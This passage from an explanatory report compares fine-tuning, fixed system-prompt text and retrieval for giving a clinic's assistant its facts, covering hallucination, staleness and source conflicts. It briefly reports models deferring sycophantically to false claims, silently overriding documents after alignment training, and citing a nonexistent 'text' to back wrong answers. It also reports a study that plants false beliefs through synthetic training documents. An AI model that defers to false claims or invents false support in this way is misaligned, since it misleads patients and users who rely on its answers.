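| Mixed, 70% uninformed | 73% | 70.8% |

The clinic's opening time shows why recall drops when 70% of tokens are uninformed. The uninformed model assigns 5% to 8:00 and 60% to 9:00, while the informed model assigns 97% to 8:00 and 2% to 9:00. If 30% of tokens are uninformed, 69% of training answers contain 8:00. If 70% are uninformed, 33% contain 8:00 and 43% contain 9:00, so the wrong time becomes the most common answer. The more confidently a model is wrong about a fact, the smaller the share of uninformed tokens would need to be.

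Small models forgot much more. Qwen3-1.7B's general ability fell from 56.5% to 14.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and to 40.3% with the half-and-half mixture. It also became worse at using facts in its prompt. Before training, it answered every question correctly when the prompt contained the relevant facts among 50 others. Its accuracy fell to 9% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts and to 79% after the half-and-half mixture. A developer who plans to combine training with retrieval should therefore test whether the trained model still uses the passages it receives. Kujanpää and colleagues' distilled models mostly still used them.

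### What accuracy leaves out

These experiments mostly measured accuracy. Kujanpää et al. and Hardalov et al. counted or scored correct answers, and Cho et al. scored answers against references. Eyuboglu et al. measured accuracy, translation quality and the probability the model assigned to the right answer. None of these measures is a hallucination rate, because an invented answer and an admission of ignorance both lower the score.

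Kujanpää and colleagues asked, for example, when a politician called Essid had proposed his cabinet. The untrained Llama replied that it could not find any information about this, while the distilled model gave the correct date. This is a clear improvement, but the experiment doesn't show whether the distilled model would still reply that it had no information about a politician who was not in the documents. Training on thousands of confident answers could easily make that reply less likely, for the same reasons that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts does. Hardalov and colleagues removed unanswerable questions from their tests, so their results don't answer this question either.

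*MIXSD* comes closest to measuring hallucination. After ordinary fine-tuning on a larger set of invented facts, about half of Qwen3-1.7B's wrong answers on MMLU mentioned invented people or places unrelated to the question. With the mixed training, at most 3.4% did. A clinic's model with the same fault might name one of the clinic's nurses when asked about history.

*Domain Specific Specialization in Low-Resource Settings* (2026) reports hallucinations in models trained to memorise 2,000 lines of local information in Turkish. Models trained on 500 examples that included the relevant regulation reached 96.7% accuracy. The two training sets also differed in size and format, so this is only weak evidence that memorising caused the hallucinations.

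### Mistakes that are hard to trace and correct

A student learns the teacher's mistakes along with its correct answers. If the teacher misreads the price list and gives a B12 injection the vitamin D price of £45, training rewards the student for doing the same. Kujanpää and colleagues' teacher, the untrained model, was marked wrong on between 1.6% and 15.7% of the test questions even when it was given the right document, though some of these were marking errors. Asking about the same price in several ways might expose a misreading, because the teacher would probably not repeat it every time. The clinic could also check the teacher's answers against the list before training, which is practical for 200 facts but not for a large collection.

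Once training is over, there is no passage in the prompt to show a patient who doubts an answer, but the model may still refer to one. Kujanpää and colleagues' distilled Llama began several answers with "According to the text" or "According to the article", although its prompt contained no text. It probably picked up the phrase from the teacher model, which did have a text. This is harmless when the answer is right. But a distilled Qwen model, when asked who was the first head of the Armenian Church, named Bartholomew instead of Gregory and supported this with details of what the text "specifically states". A reader would have good reason to trust that answer more than a plain guess.

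Correcting a single fact is also difficult. To change a price stored in the weights, the clinic has to train the model again or use a method that edits individual facts. *MIXSD* compares the two approaches on facts the models already knew. MEMIT, a method that locates and changes the weights associated with a fact, left general ability nearly unchanged, but only 53% to 70% of its edits succeeded. Ordinary fine-tuning learned the edits but cut average general ability to between 7.8% and 39.4%. The mixed training, with 30% of tokens uninformed, was about as accurate on the edits as ordinary fine-tuning and kept more than 90% of the general ability of the two larger models.

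Replacing a fact is easier when each document has its own cartridge, but cartridges are still hard to inspect. Hardalov and colleagues warn that a cartridge may retain private information in a form that is difficult to audit or remove. If a nurse leaves and asks the clinic to delete her name, staff can search a written prompt to confirm that it is gone. They cannot search a cartridge or a set of weights for it. Even if the model does not mention her when asked, her name could still be stored there.

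## When the text lacks the answer or contradicts the model's memory

A distilled model answers without a text, so nothing in its prompt can contradict what it memorised. A model that has the facts in its prompt can depart from the text or invent an answer that the text doesn't contain. Both can happen whether a developer wrote the text in advance or a search found it.

### Four combinations of text and memory

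The text and the model's memory can each be right or wrong about a fact. The table gives an example of each combination at the clinic.

| Text | Memory | Example | A good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Both put the adult limit for paracetamol at 4 grams a day | 4 grams |
| Right | Wrong | The clinic has moved, and the training data contained its old address | The new address |
| Wrong | Right | A typing error in the text puts the paracetamol limit at 40 grams | A warning that the text seems wrong, and a referral to staff |
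| Wrong | Wrong | The clinic has moved, but nobody has updated the text | The address in the text, with the date when staff last checked it |

In both the new address and the typing error, the model's memory conflicts with the text, so the model has to judge which source is more likely to be wrong. Suppose the text is wrong about 1% of the clinic's own details and the model's memory about 30%, and the errors are independent. When exactly one of them is wrong, the odds that it is the memory are 0.99 × 0.30 to 0.01 × 0.70, or about 42 to 1. For common medical facts, the memory may also be wrong only 1% of the time, which makes the odds even. A sensible rule is therefore for the model to follow the text on the clinic's own affairs and point out any conflict about general medicine. *MemToC* (2026), a test of conflicts between memory and tools, includes an instruction to state such a discrepancy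 in one sentence before answering.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, define a hallucination as a claim that is false in a chosen reference world. Their definition includes a rule for which source to believe when sources disagree, which they call a conflict policy. In some of their simulated rooms, a notice board contradicted what the models had already observed. The policy was to trust the observations, but the models consistently relied on the notices.

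### How readily models follow the text

*Grounding LLMs to In-prompt Instructions* (Addlesee, 2024), an early test, put healthcare and finance information that the models could not have seen in training into the prompt, and varied both the instructions and the way the facts were presented. One wording, the "Jodie" prompt, raised accuracy by up to 28% and by 12% on average. So some of the models' errors came from failing to use information that was already in the prompt.

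Other early studies seemed to contradict one another. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models ignored an altered document about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed one about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the gap to how the researchers made the false documents. Longpre and colleagues swapped one name for another, so the rest of the passage still fit the original name. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

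Jeripity Venkata also tested five newer models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. In the first version of the test, each prompt contained one false sentence, such as one giving the wrong name for a film's director. In the second, the model answered without the false sentence, then saw it after a remark that a new source disagreed. The third version, run on 100 of the questions, added an instruction to the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. "Obscure" refers to the third of the questions whose subjects had the fewest Wikipedia views, and "famous" to the third whose subjects had the most.

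| Model | False sentence alone | After answering, obscure | After answering, famous | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

The instruction had a far larger effect than any other factor. When instructed to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer every time.

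These figures somewhat overstate how often the models went against a correct memory. Without the false sentence, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and Gemini 46%, so in many trials the model's memory was wrong too. But GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini followed the false sentence at least 97% of the time even for the famous subjects, where their memory was more likely to be right. DeepSeek's lower rates after it had answered are partly due to hedging, since about a quarter of those replies gave neither answer.

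This is mostly reassuring for the clinic, because its prices are less widely known than any film and the model should have no earlier memory of them that competes with the text. Retrieval carries a small extra risk in a long conversation. After a failed search, the model may answer a question from memory and receive the right passage only later, whereas a fixed text is in the prompt before the first reply.

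Models do not always defer so easily. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested models on multiple-choice exam questions, which a model can often work out for itself. They added a sentence endorsing a wrong option and attributed it to the user, an unnamed acquaintance, an expert, a reference work, several independent sources or a lookup tool. The models followed the claim more often when the source seemed more credible, and more often when its stated accuracy was 90% than when it was 20%. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

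Shapira and colleagues then added questions that a model had answered incorrectly, each with a claim endorsing the right option. Claude Opus 5 adopted the claim 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a credible source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Half of the claims were true, so a model that accepted only the true ones would have had a rate of 50%. Sonnet 5 accepted nearly every claim from a credible source, including many false ones, while Opus 5 must have rejected many true ones.

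System prompts that warned the models against deferring to the user also made them less likely to accept credible sources. A clinic that tells its assistant to distrust patients' claims about prices should therefore check that the assistant still follows the price list. Most of the sources in this experiment were described in the user's message, so a price list in the system prompt might be less affected.

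A conflict with memory seems to matter less when the task is to restate data. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models turn true and false facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. On a scale from 1 to 5, the main judge, Kimi K3, rated the output for false facts only 0.05 points lower than the output for true facts. The difference was three to four times larger with a DeepSeek judge, so part of a measured difference can come from the judge. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), however, argues that alignment training, which developers use to make models helpful and safe, can make them silently override a document.

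### System message or retrieved passage

If models treat the system message as more authoritative than a search result, a fact might influence them more when it appears in the system message. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly by placing the same fact in the system message and then in a retrieved passage. Shapira and colleagues made a similar comparison, between a wrong answer returned by a lookup tool and a user's report that the tool had returned it. For most models, the report had nearly as much influence as the tool's output, so the apparent strength of the evidence probably mattered more than its place in the prompt.

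Placement affects how well some models follow rules. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compared putting the same 160 rules for an essay in the system prompt with putting them in the user's message. Moving the rules to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku, lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. These results concern rules rather than facts, but they give no reason to expect that one position is best for every model.

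*Believe It or Not* (2025) tested ways to make models answer as if an invented fact were true. Pasting a description of the fact into the system prompt worked worse than having Claude write many system prompts and keeping the best one. Even the best prompt worked less well than training the model on synthetic documents that presented the fact as true, especially when the fact was egregiously false. A plain statement in the system prompt can therefore have less influence when it strongly contradicts what the model learned in training.

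The system message can also specify which source the model should rely on. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) tested such instructions with Qwen3-8B. Telling the model to rely only on the user lowered its score for resisting incorrect claims from 0.453 to 0.332, and telling it to rely only on documents also weakened its resistance. Telling it to rely only on its own knowledge raised the score to 0.565 without making it less receptive to correct claims. That instruction would be useless for the clinic's prices, which the model has never learned, but it might help with the paracetamol error.

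A text can also contradict itself. Suppose the clinic raises the price of a B12 injection from £35 to £40 and adds the new price at the end of the system message without deleting the old line. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven models consistently favoured earlier evidence when two supplied texts disagreed. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) found the same for conflicting instructions. When both instructions were in the system message, models followed the later one in only 11% to 36% of the replies that clearly followed either. The clinic's assistant may well keep quoting £35, so staff should replace the old line rather than just add a correction.

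### Why an incomplete text can encourage guessing

A text can be about the right subject and still not answer the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question that asks which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave error code 404 its name. A passage that explains what a 404 error means is highly relevant, but it doesn't name the laboratory.

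*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a text sufficient if it contains the information needed for a definite and plausible answer. A text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient. The definition does not require the answer to be true, so a price list with a typing error is still sufficient. One can therefore check a text without knowing the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's sufficiency labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

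Joren and colleagues then asked models questions with and without supplied text and sorted the replies into correct answers, abstentions and hallucinations (any other answer). When text was supplied, the abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Much of that fall is welcome, because the text often contained the answer. But Gemma, a smaller model, hallucinated on 10.2% of questions without text and on 66.1% with insufficient text. Questions that a search fails to answer are probably harder than average, which may explain part of the increase.

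The researchers suggest that any supplied text makes a model more confident. A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a patient asks for the price of a B12 injection, which nobody wrote down. Without any text, the model gives "I don't know" a score of 0 and each of ten plausible prices a score of −3. The probability that it abstains is 1/(1 + 10e⁻³), or 67%. Now suppose the prompt includes "Vitamin D injection: £45", which contains no evidence about B12 but raises the score of £45 from −3 to 1. The probability of abstaining drops to 24%, and the probability of answering £45 rises to 65%.

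Training may add to the problem. If nearly every training example with a supplied text also has its answer in that text, the model can learn to treat any supplied text as containing the answer. Irrelevant text can also displace correct answers. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that in over 60% of cases, six models dropped an answer they had learned in training when the prompt contained other text, whether or not it was relevant.

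Newer models can recognise missing information very well in simple settings. In *HalluWorld*, GPT-5.5 hallucinated on 0.1% of questions about the limits of what it had seen in a simulated grid of rooms, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 3.4%. These questions explicitly allowed the answer "can't determine". The models had more trouble judging when to abstain in records of real programming tasks, which contained 30,000 to 60,000 characters of commands and output.

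Joren and colleagues advise against making an assistant abstain whenever a second model judges the text insufficient, because the large models they tested still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly with insufficient text. Some of those correct answers came from memory and others from lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. They instead trained a small statistical model to predict hallucinations from the second model's judgment and the main model's confidence. This raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10% among the questions the main model answered. Fine-tuning on examples with the answer "I don't know" was less successful, since the models still hallucinated more often than they abstained.

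The strict rule would probably suit the clinic better, since its facts are not public and abstaining would lose few correct answers. A retrieval system can also search again before it abstains. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* describes a product that does this. If a user asks for the specifications of the server used in a project, a single search may find only the server's ID, which the product can then look up in another database. An assistant with a fixed text has nowhere else to look, so it can only abstain or pass the patient to staff.

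### Unanswerable questions in commercial products

The 18 unanswerable questions that Do Rosario and colleagues put to three commercial products came from a larger test of 1,000 factual questions. The researchers had collected one web document for each question, and 18 of the documents turned out not to contain the answer. They had not planned these gaps but kept them to test whether a product would decline to answer.

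Across all 1,000 questions, each asked three times in August 2026, CustomGPT.ai's product abstained 11.1% of the time, OpenAI's 3.3% and Google's 0.2%. When they answered, they were almost equally accurate, at 97.5%, 98.0% and 97.0% respectively. On the unanswerable questions, Google's product answered almost every time, while the other two mostly declined. Those two differed by a single question, which could easily be chance.

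Only OpenAI's and Google's products received a system message telling them to rely on the documents and how to decline, because CustomGPT.ai's platform did not accept one. This probably put CustomGPT.ai, the researchers' employer, at a disadvantage, yet its product abstained most often. OpenAI's and Google's products are easier to compare because their instructions were identical. Google's product still hardly ever declined, so telling a model to decline is not always enough. The products also differed in their language models and search methods, and the test cannot separate the effects of these differences.

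Frequent abstention also leaves answerable questions unanswered. CustomGPT.ai's product abstained 289 times on questions whose answers were in the collection. In 258 of those cases, its search had returned no citations, so it seems to decline when the search finds nothing. Google's product nearly always received some passages and nearly always answered. Most wrong answers from both products also came with passages.

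To weigh errors against abstentions, the researchers gave a correct answer 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −4. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − 4(1 − p) points on average, so answering beats abstaining only if p is above 80%. They also gave −4 for any answer to an unanswerable question, even if the answer was true. OpenAI's product scored 0.862, Google's 0.793 and CustomGPT.ai's 0.767, although Google's had the highest plain accuracy, at 96.8%. The clinic could choose its own penalty. If a wrong closing time would waste a patient's afternoon and telephoning would take two minutes, the penalty should be well above 4.

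### True facts that a character should not know

In role-play, a model can make an error by using a fact from memory that is true but that its character could not know yet. For example, if a developer's system message has the model play Harry Potter in his first year at school, the model may describe a spell that Harry learns years later, because it learned the whole story in training.

*Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play* (Sadeq, Xie and colleagues, 2024) calls this a temporal hallucination. It uses the term "cross-universe hallucination" for cases where a character accepts a premise from another story. One test question asked Anakin from *Star Wars* how his friendship with Spock from *Star Trek* had influenced him, and the basic system answered as if the friendship were real. The paper's dataset contains 72,000 such interviews with more than 2,000 characters from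 films and plays.

The RoleFact method combines a fixed profile of the character with scenes retrieved from the script. The model first drafts a reply and splits it into factual claims. It keeps every claim that the retrieved scenes support. For each remaining claim, it judges several times whether the story supports it, and keeps the claim if at least 60% of the judgments are yes. Finally, it rewrites the reply without the rejected claims.

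With GPT-3.5, RoleFact raised the share of supported claims from 61% to 72% on questions designed to mislead the character. In interviews about particular scenes, temporal hallucinations fell from 26.5 to 14.7 per 100 replies. Many probably remained because the second check tests whether a claim fits the whole story, so a true fact about a later scene can pass. Raising the 60% threshold reduced temporal hallucinations further but made the replies less informative.

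Relying on the retrieved scenes alone worked less well. A version that deleted every claim the scenes did not support scored only 65%, and its replies averaged 2.8 supported claims, against 3.7 for RoleFact. When Sadeq and colleagues disguised the names so that the model could not draw on its memory of the story, RoleFact's score fell from 72% to 56%. Removing the retrieved scenes lowered the score from 72% to 58%, and removing the fixed profile lowered it to 64%. Because the scenes and the profile contained different information, the larger drop from removing the scenes does not show that retrieval is the better way to supply the same facts.

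Later models also often failed to stay within a character's knowledge. *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 models, including DeepSeek-R1 in a later revision, on 990 questions to nine famous characters. Half of the questions contained a mistake that the character should correct, and the other half mentioned something the character could not know. No model reached 65% on either kind. GPT-4o corrected 44.2% of the mistakes and expressed doubt or refused on 52.2% of the questions beyond the character's knowledge. When GPT-3.5 played Isaac Newton, it rightly denied that Marie Curie was a scientist of his time, but then showed knowledge of her that Newton could not have had.

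## How facts go out of date, and which to fix or retrieve

A model that follows its text closely will also repeat anything out of date in it. Suppose the clinic raises the price of a B12 injection from £35 to £40 on 1 March. With a fixed text, the assistant quotes £35 until someone edits the line, then £40 from the next conversation on. Staff can at least find the old price by searching the text.

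If the price is in the weights, the assistant quotes £35 until the clinic retrains the model. General-purpose models go out of date in the same way after their *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which their training data contains little or nothing. The data probably also covers the months just before the cutoff less fully, because people are still writing about recent events when the developer collects it.

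A retrieval index contains copies of the documents as they were when a program last processed them. If staff correct the price list but nobody runs the program again, the search keeps returning the old price of £35. If the program adds the new line without deleting the old one, the search may well return both, because they are almost identical. The assistant may then quote whichever price appears first, since the models Yang, Liu and colleagues tested favoured the earlier of two conflicting texts.

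In *Efficient LLM Distillation for Bangladesh Legal Context*, Kamal, Zaman and colleagues (2026) describe a legal assistant that runs offline on a phone. They removed repealed provisions before building the search index so that the search would not return void law as current. The app includes both the statutes and the index, so a new act reaches users only when they install a new version. Although the app searches its collection for every question, its facts go out of date just as they would in a fixed text.

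Few researchers have measured how much an old index harms answers. The clearest evidence is still Lewis and colleagues' test on political office-holders, in which accuracy fell sharply when the index was two years old. Every office in the test had changed hands, so the drop shows the effect of stale facts but can't be used to estimate how many facts go stale in two years. No published experiment seems to have mixed current and outdated versions of the same passages in known proportions, which would be closer to a real collection.

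### Old pages and skipped searches

A live web search can return old pages as well as new ones. Bersin's *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers* describes a case from a BBC-led study of chatbots' answers about the news. When asked whether bird flu was a reason to worry, Microsoft's Copilot replied that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Its source was a BBC article from 2006. If the reply matched the article, it would have passed a test of factual consistency with its source despite being out of date.

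Tech Brew (2025) reports that chatbots in the BBC-led study had trouble keeping track of Europe's newest leaders and the new pope. The consumer organisation Which? found that Copilot and Google's search overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. ChatGPT recommended a pensions advice service that no longer exists. It is often hard to tell from such answers alone whether a product retrieved an old page or relied on its weights.

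A search ranks pages largely by how well they match the question, and an article about a vaccine trial matches just as well twenty years later. Favouring newer pages would help with news, but age is a poor guide to whether a fact is out of date. Kamal and colleagues kept acts going back to 1799 because colonial-era statutes are still in force in Bangladesh, but last week's staff rota at the clinic is already useless. It would help more to store the date someone last checked each fact, or a note of which document replaces which.

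A product with a search tool may also fail to use it. According to The AI Downside's *Gemini Often Won't Search the Web* (2026), a critical blog post, Google's software decides for each question whether to give its Gemini model the search tool. One user reported that asking about the weather in English led to a search, but asking in Finnish did not. The post relies on user reports and a leaked system prompt, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. When it does, the user gets an answer no newer than the model's training data from a product that appears to be connected to the web.

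In *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones*, the trade site Search Engine World tested several assistants on facts that had recently changed and on facts that had not. On 44 changed facts, 242 of 1,500 answers (16%) were outdated or wrong. On unchanged facts, such as the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, no assistant invented a change. This is expected, because an assistant that relies on old information still gets unchanged facts right. The overall error rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions. If only one question in ten concerned a changed fact, the same assistants would be wrong on about 1.6% of all questions, even though they would be no more accurate on changed facts.

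Chatbots' answers can also change when the facts have not. For the 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They marked the answers to 22 questions by hand, ranging from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Their five criteria included timeliness, which covers whether a model accounts for the possibility that its information is out of date, and consistency, which means giving materially the same answer over time and across different wordings.

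Full Fact found that many chatbot answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. In a handful of cases, answers to the same question were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer. Chatbots also presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, so a line in a fixed text should state where a rule applies as well as when.

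A chatbot that uses search may be wrong on Sunday and right on Monday about a fact that did not change. The search may have returned different pages, or the software may have searched only on Monday. The company may also have updated the model, or the random choice of tokens may have produced a different answer. A developer can separate some of these causes by recording every search and what it returned. Putting the fact in fixed text in the system prompt rules out the two causes that involve searching. If that text is out of date, the assistant will probably be wrong on both days, so more patients will get the wrong answer, but the mistake will be easier to notice and correct.

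### How long a fixed text keeps its lead

A rough calculation shows how staleness can cancel out the advantage of a fixed text. The numbers are invented and purely illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| c | Coverage, the share of questions whose answers are in the fixed text | 0.95 |
| s | Share of the facts in the text that are stale | 0 at first |
| e | Chance that the model misreads a current fact in the fixed text | 0.04 |
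| r | Share of questions for which the search finds the right passage | 0.85 |
| d | Chance that the model misreads a retrieved passage | 0.03 |
| h | Chance of a false answer when the prompt lacks the fact | 0.5 |

The share of questions that get a false answer is then:

Fixed text: (1 − c)h + c[s + (1 − s)e]

Retrieval: (1 − r)h + r·d

When the fixed text is fresh, guesses on uncovered questions contribute 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%, and misreadings contribute 0.95 × 0.04, or 3.8%, for a total of 6.3%. Retrieval has more guesses, 0.15 × 0.5 or 7.5%, and about 2.6% from misreadings, for a total of about 10%. The fixed text therefore starts 3.75 points lower.

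Each percentage point of staleness adds about 0.91 points to the fixed text's error, because 95% of questions depend on the text and the model would have read 96% of those facts correctly. The fixed text loses its 3.75-point lead when the stale share, s, reaches 3.75/0.912, or about 4.1%, which is about eight of the clinic's 200 facts. If each fact changes at random at a rate of 0.2 a year, or once in five years on average, the stale share after t years is 1 − e^(−0.2t). It reaches 4.1% after about two and a half months.

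The calculation assumes that patients ask about every fact equally often and that a stale line always produces a false answer. It also assumes that facts change independently, although a real clinic may raise all its prices on the same day. Most importantly, it assumes that the clinic updates the index as soon as a fact changes.

Suppose instead that nobody updates the index, so that it has the same stale share s as the text. Retrieval's error becomes (1 − r)h + r[s + (1 − s)d], which rises by about 0.82 points for each point of staleness. The fixed text then has the lower error rate until 43% of the facts are stale, almost three years later. At that point, both methods give false answers to about 45% of questions. So retrieval beats an ageing text only if someone maintains the index. For 200 facts, maintaining the text is just as easy, and a program could rebuild it every night from the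 database that feeds the index. The clinic would not have that option with a collection of 100,000 documents.

The result also depends heavily on search quality. If r rises from 0.85 to 0.90, the fixed text's lead lasts only about four weeks. Above 0.93, retrieval is better from the first day. But if the index contains the same facts as the text, it covers at most 95% of questions, so to pass 0.93 the search would have to find about 98% of the lines that exist.

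Abstention also changes the comparison, because most of retrieval's errors here are guesses after a failed search. If the model guesses falsely only 10% of the time when it lacks the fact, the error rate is 4.3% with a fresh fixed text and 4.1% with retrieval. If it abstains the other 90% of the time, retrieval is less useful because it leaves 13.5% of questions unanswered, compared with 4.5% for the fixed text.

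### Dated facts in published system prompts

Anthropic's published prompts are an example of fixed text that goes out of date. For its current models, Anthropic publishes a version that it uses in some chats with web search turned off, but not the versions for chats with search turned on. Most of each published prompt covers topics such as refusals and tone, but a short section near the end gives instructions for when the model's knowledge may be out of date.

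The newest of the three prompts below is from Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a German-language page that gives the prompt in English. The two older ones are from Anthropic's earlier collection.

| Model | Date of prompt | Stated cutoff | Most recent models listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | Beginning of August 2025 | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 |
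| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | End of January 2026 | Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | End of June 2026 | Fable 5.1, Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 |

The time between the cutoff and the prompt fell from about six and a half months to two, though these are different kinds of model. The gap between the cutoff and the current date then keeps growing while people use the model. The product lists also aged quickly. The prompt for Opus 4.6, dated 5 February, listed Sonnet 4.5 among the most recent models, but Sonnet 4.6 had its own prompt twelve days later. The list in Fable 5's prompt included Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, and three of that list's four entries were out of date by the time of Fable 5.1.

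Anthropic warns the model that its information may be out of date. The Fable 5.1 prompt follows its product list with the sentence "Claude's product knowledge ends here" and adds that details may have changed. For questions about current office-holders, the model should give its latest information from before the cutoff, say that the answer "may be outdated", and suggest web search. The April prompt for Opus 4.7 had much the same rule in more words.

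The newer prompt also deals more directly with guessing. In April, Anthropic told Opus 4.7 to say when it was not absolutely certain that something it recalled was true and relevant. In September, Anthropic told Fable 5.1 to point out any web address, figure or name that it could not verify. Under the September prompt, a model with no real basis for one "says it doesn't know rather than guessing". A rule like this would lower h in the calculation above if the model followed it, but the prompt is not evidence of how often it does.

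Some facts in these prompts correct what the model probably learned in training. All three prompts include an instruction not to refer people to NEDA, an American eating-disorder organisation whose helpline has closed, and give another helpline to use instead. Old web pages still recommend the closed helpline, so what the model learned probably conflicts with the prompt. The closure is permanent, so it is a good fact to fix in the prompt. But the new helpline could also close, and the instruction to use it would then do harm until someone edited it.

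Other facts need to be in the prompt only until a newer model has been trained on data that includes them. Willison notes that the prompt for Opus 4.6 included the name of the US president and the date of the inauguration, because the model would otherwise answer that Donald Trump was not president. Anthropic removed the line for Opus 4.7, whose training cutoff was a year after the inauguration.

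Willison (2026) quotes a notice in the prompt for Opus 5 that is a good example of how to write a fact that may change. It describes how Anthropic suspended access to two models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. Along with these dates, the notice includes a link to a company statement, an explanation that the events happened after the model's training data ended, and an instruction to check for newer information when the model can search. A clinic could write its own lines the same way: "Flu vaccination: £20, checked on 1 October, look up the current price if possible."

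The other rules on searching are harder to examine. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 where one of its instructions came from. The model replied that the published prompt was only one layer, and that further blocks, including guidelines for web search and citations, depended on which features were switched on. This fits Anthropic's statement that it uses other versions of the prompt when search is on, though a model's description of its own prompt can be wrong.

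Willison also points out that the current date appears only once in the Fable 5.1 prompt, a few lines from the end. This placement suits caching. The model needs the date to work out how old its other facts are.

### Which facts to fix

A developer can treat different facts differently. The clinic's address may stay the same for decades, while its next free appointment changes many times a day. If a fact changes λ times a year on average and staff check it every T years, the share of time it is stale is roughly λT/2, as long as λT is small. The table shows how often staff would have to check different facts to keep that share at the illustrative 4.1%, again using invented rates of change.

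| Fact | Average time between changes | Time between checks |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 20 years | 20 months |
| Cancellation rule | 5 years | 5 months |
| Price of an injection | 1 year | 1 month |
| Which nurse works on Tuesdays | 1 month | 2 to 3 days |
| Next free appointment | Less than an hour | Not practical |

This is a reason to combine the two methods. The address and the cancellation rule can go in the fixed text, where no search can miss them. The assistant should look up appointments, and probably the rota, every time. It can query the booking system for a particular date, which is much more reliable than searching for passages with similar wording.

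Prices are in between, but the clinic usually knows about a change in advance. If the new price starts on 1 March, staff can write "£35 until the end of February, £40 from 1 March" weeks earlier, and the model then needs only the current date to choose the right one. Some facts that change often can therefore stay in the fixed text if the changes are predictable. The clinic should check doses more often than the table suggests, because an old dose in a medical instruction could injure someone, whereas an old price for a flu vaccination causes an argument at the desk.

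Retrieving only the facts that change most often can noticeably reduce false answers. Suppose 190 of the clinic's facts each change at a rate of 0.1 a year and the other ten at 2.1. The average is still 0.2 a year, but the ten account for more than half of all changes. Using the other values from the calculation above, a text with all 200 facts leads to false answers on 10.3% of questions three months after the last edit. If the clinic keeps the 190 in the text and retrieves the ten, the figure is 8.7%, compared with about 10% if it retrieves everything. The benefit could be larger in practice, because patients probably ask about appointments and rotas more often than about most other things. A search through ten facts should also miss less often than one through 200.

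Deciding when to search is harder. Agrawal and Kumar propose a classifier that starts a search when the preloaded text does not seem to cover a question, which works for missing facts but not for stale ones. If the price of a B12 injection has changed, a question about it still closely matches the old line "Vitamin B12 injection: £35", so the classifier would treat it as covered and the assistant would quote the old price without searching. Agrawal and Kumar also monitor the underlying collection for additions, edits and deletions so that they can update the preloaded text, which would otherwise go out of date like any fixed text.

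The clinic could avoid the problem for facts it knows can change by listing in the system message the subjects that the assistant must always look up, such as rotas and appointments, and leaving out their values. If last month's rota stayed in the system message, a successful search would give the assistant two conflicting texts, and a failed search would leave it with only the old rota, which it might treat as current.

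### Legal reasoning in the weights and statutes in the index

A developer can also combine training and retrieval by training a model to handle a kind of document and retrieving the documents themselves. When a document changes, only the index needs an update. In Kujanpää and colleagues' experiments, adding retrieval to a distilled model gave a small average gain. Kamal and colleagues report a much larger gain in their September 2026 phone assistant study.

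The teacher was Google's Gemma-2 model with 9 billion weights, and the student was a version with 2 billion. The collection contained 1,083 acts and 170 articles of the constitution, cut into 36,029 passages. Another model wrote questions about these passages. The teacher answered each question with three retrieved passages in its prompt, first naming the legal principle, then applying it and stating a conclusion. The student learned from 9,429 of these answers, first by predicting the teacher's words and later also by matching the teacher's probabilities.

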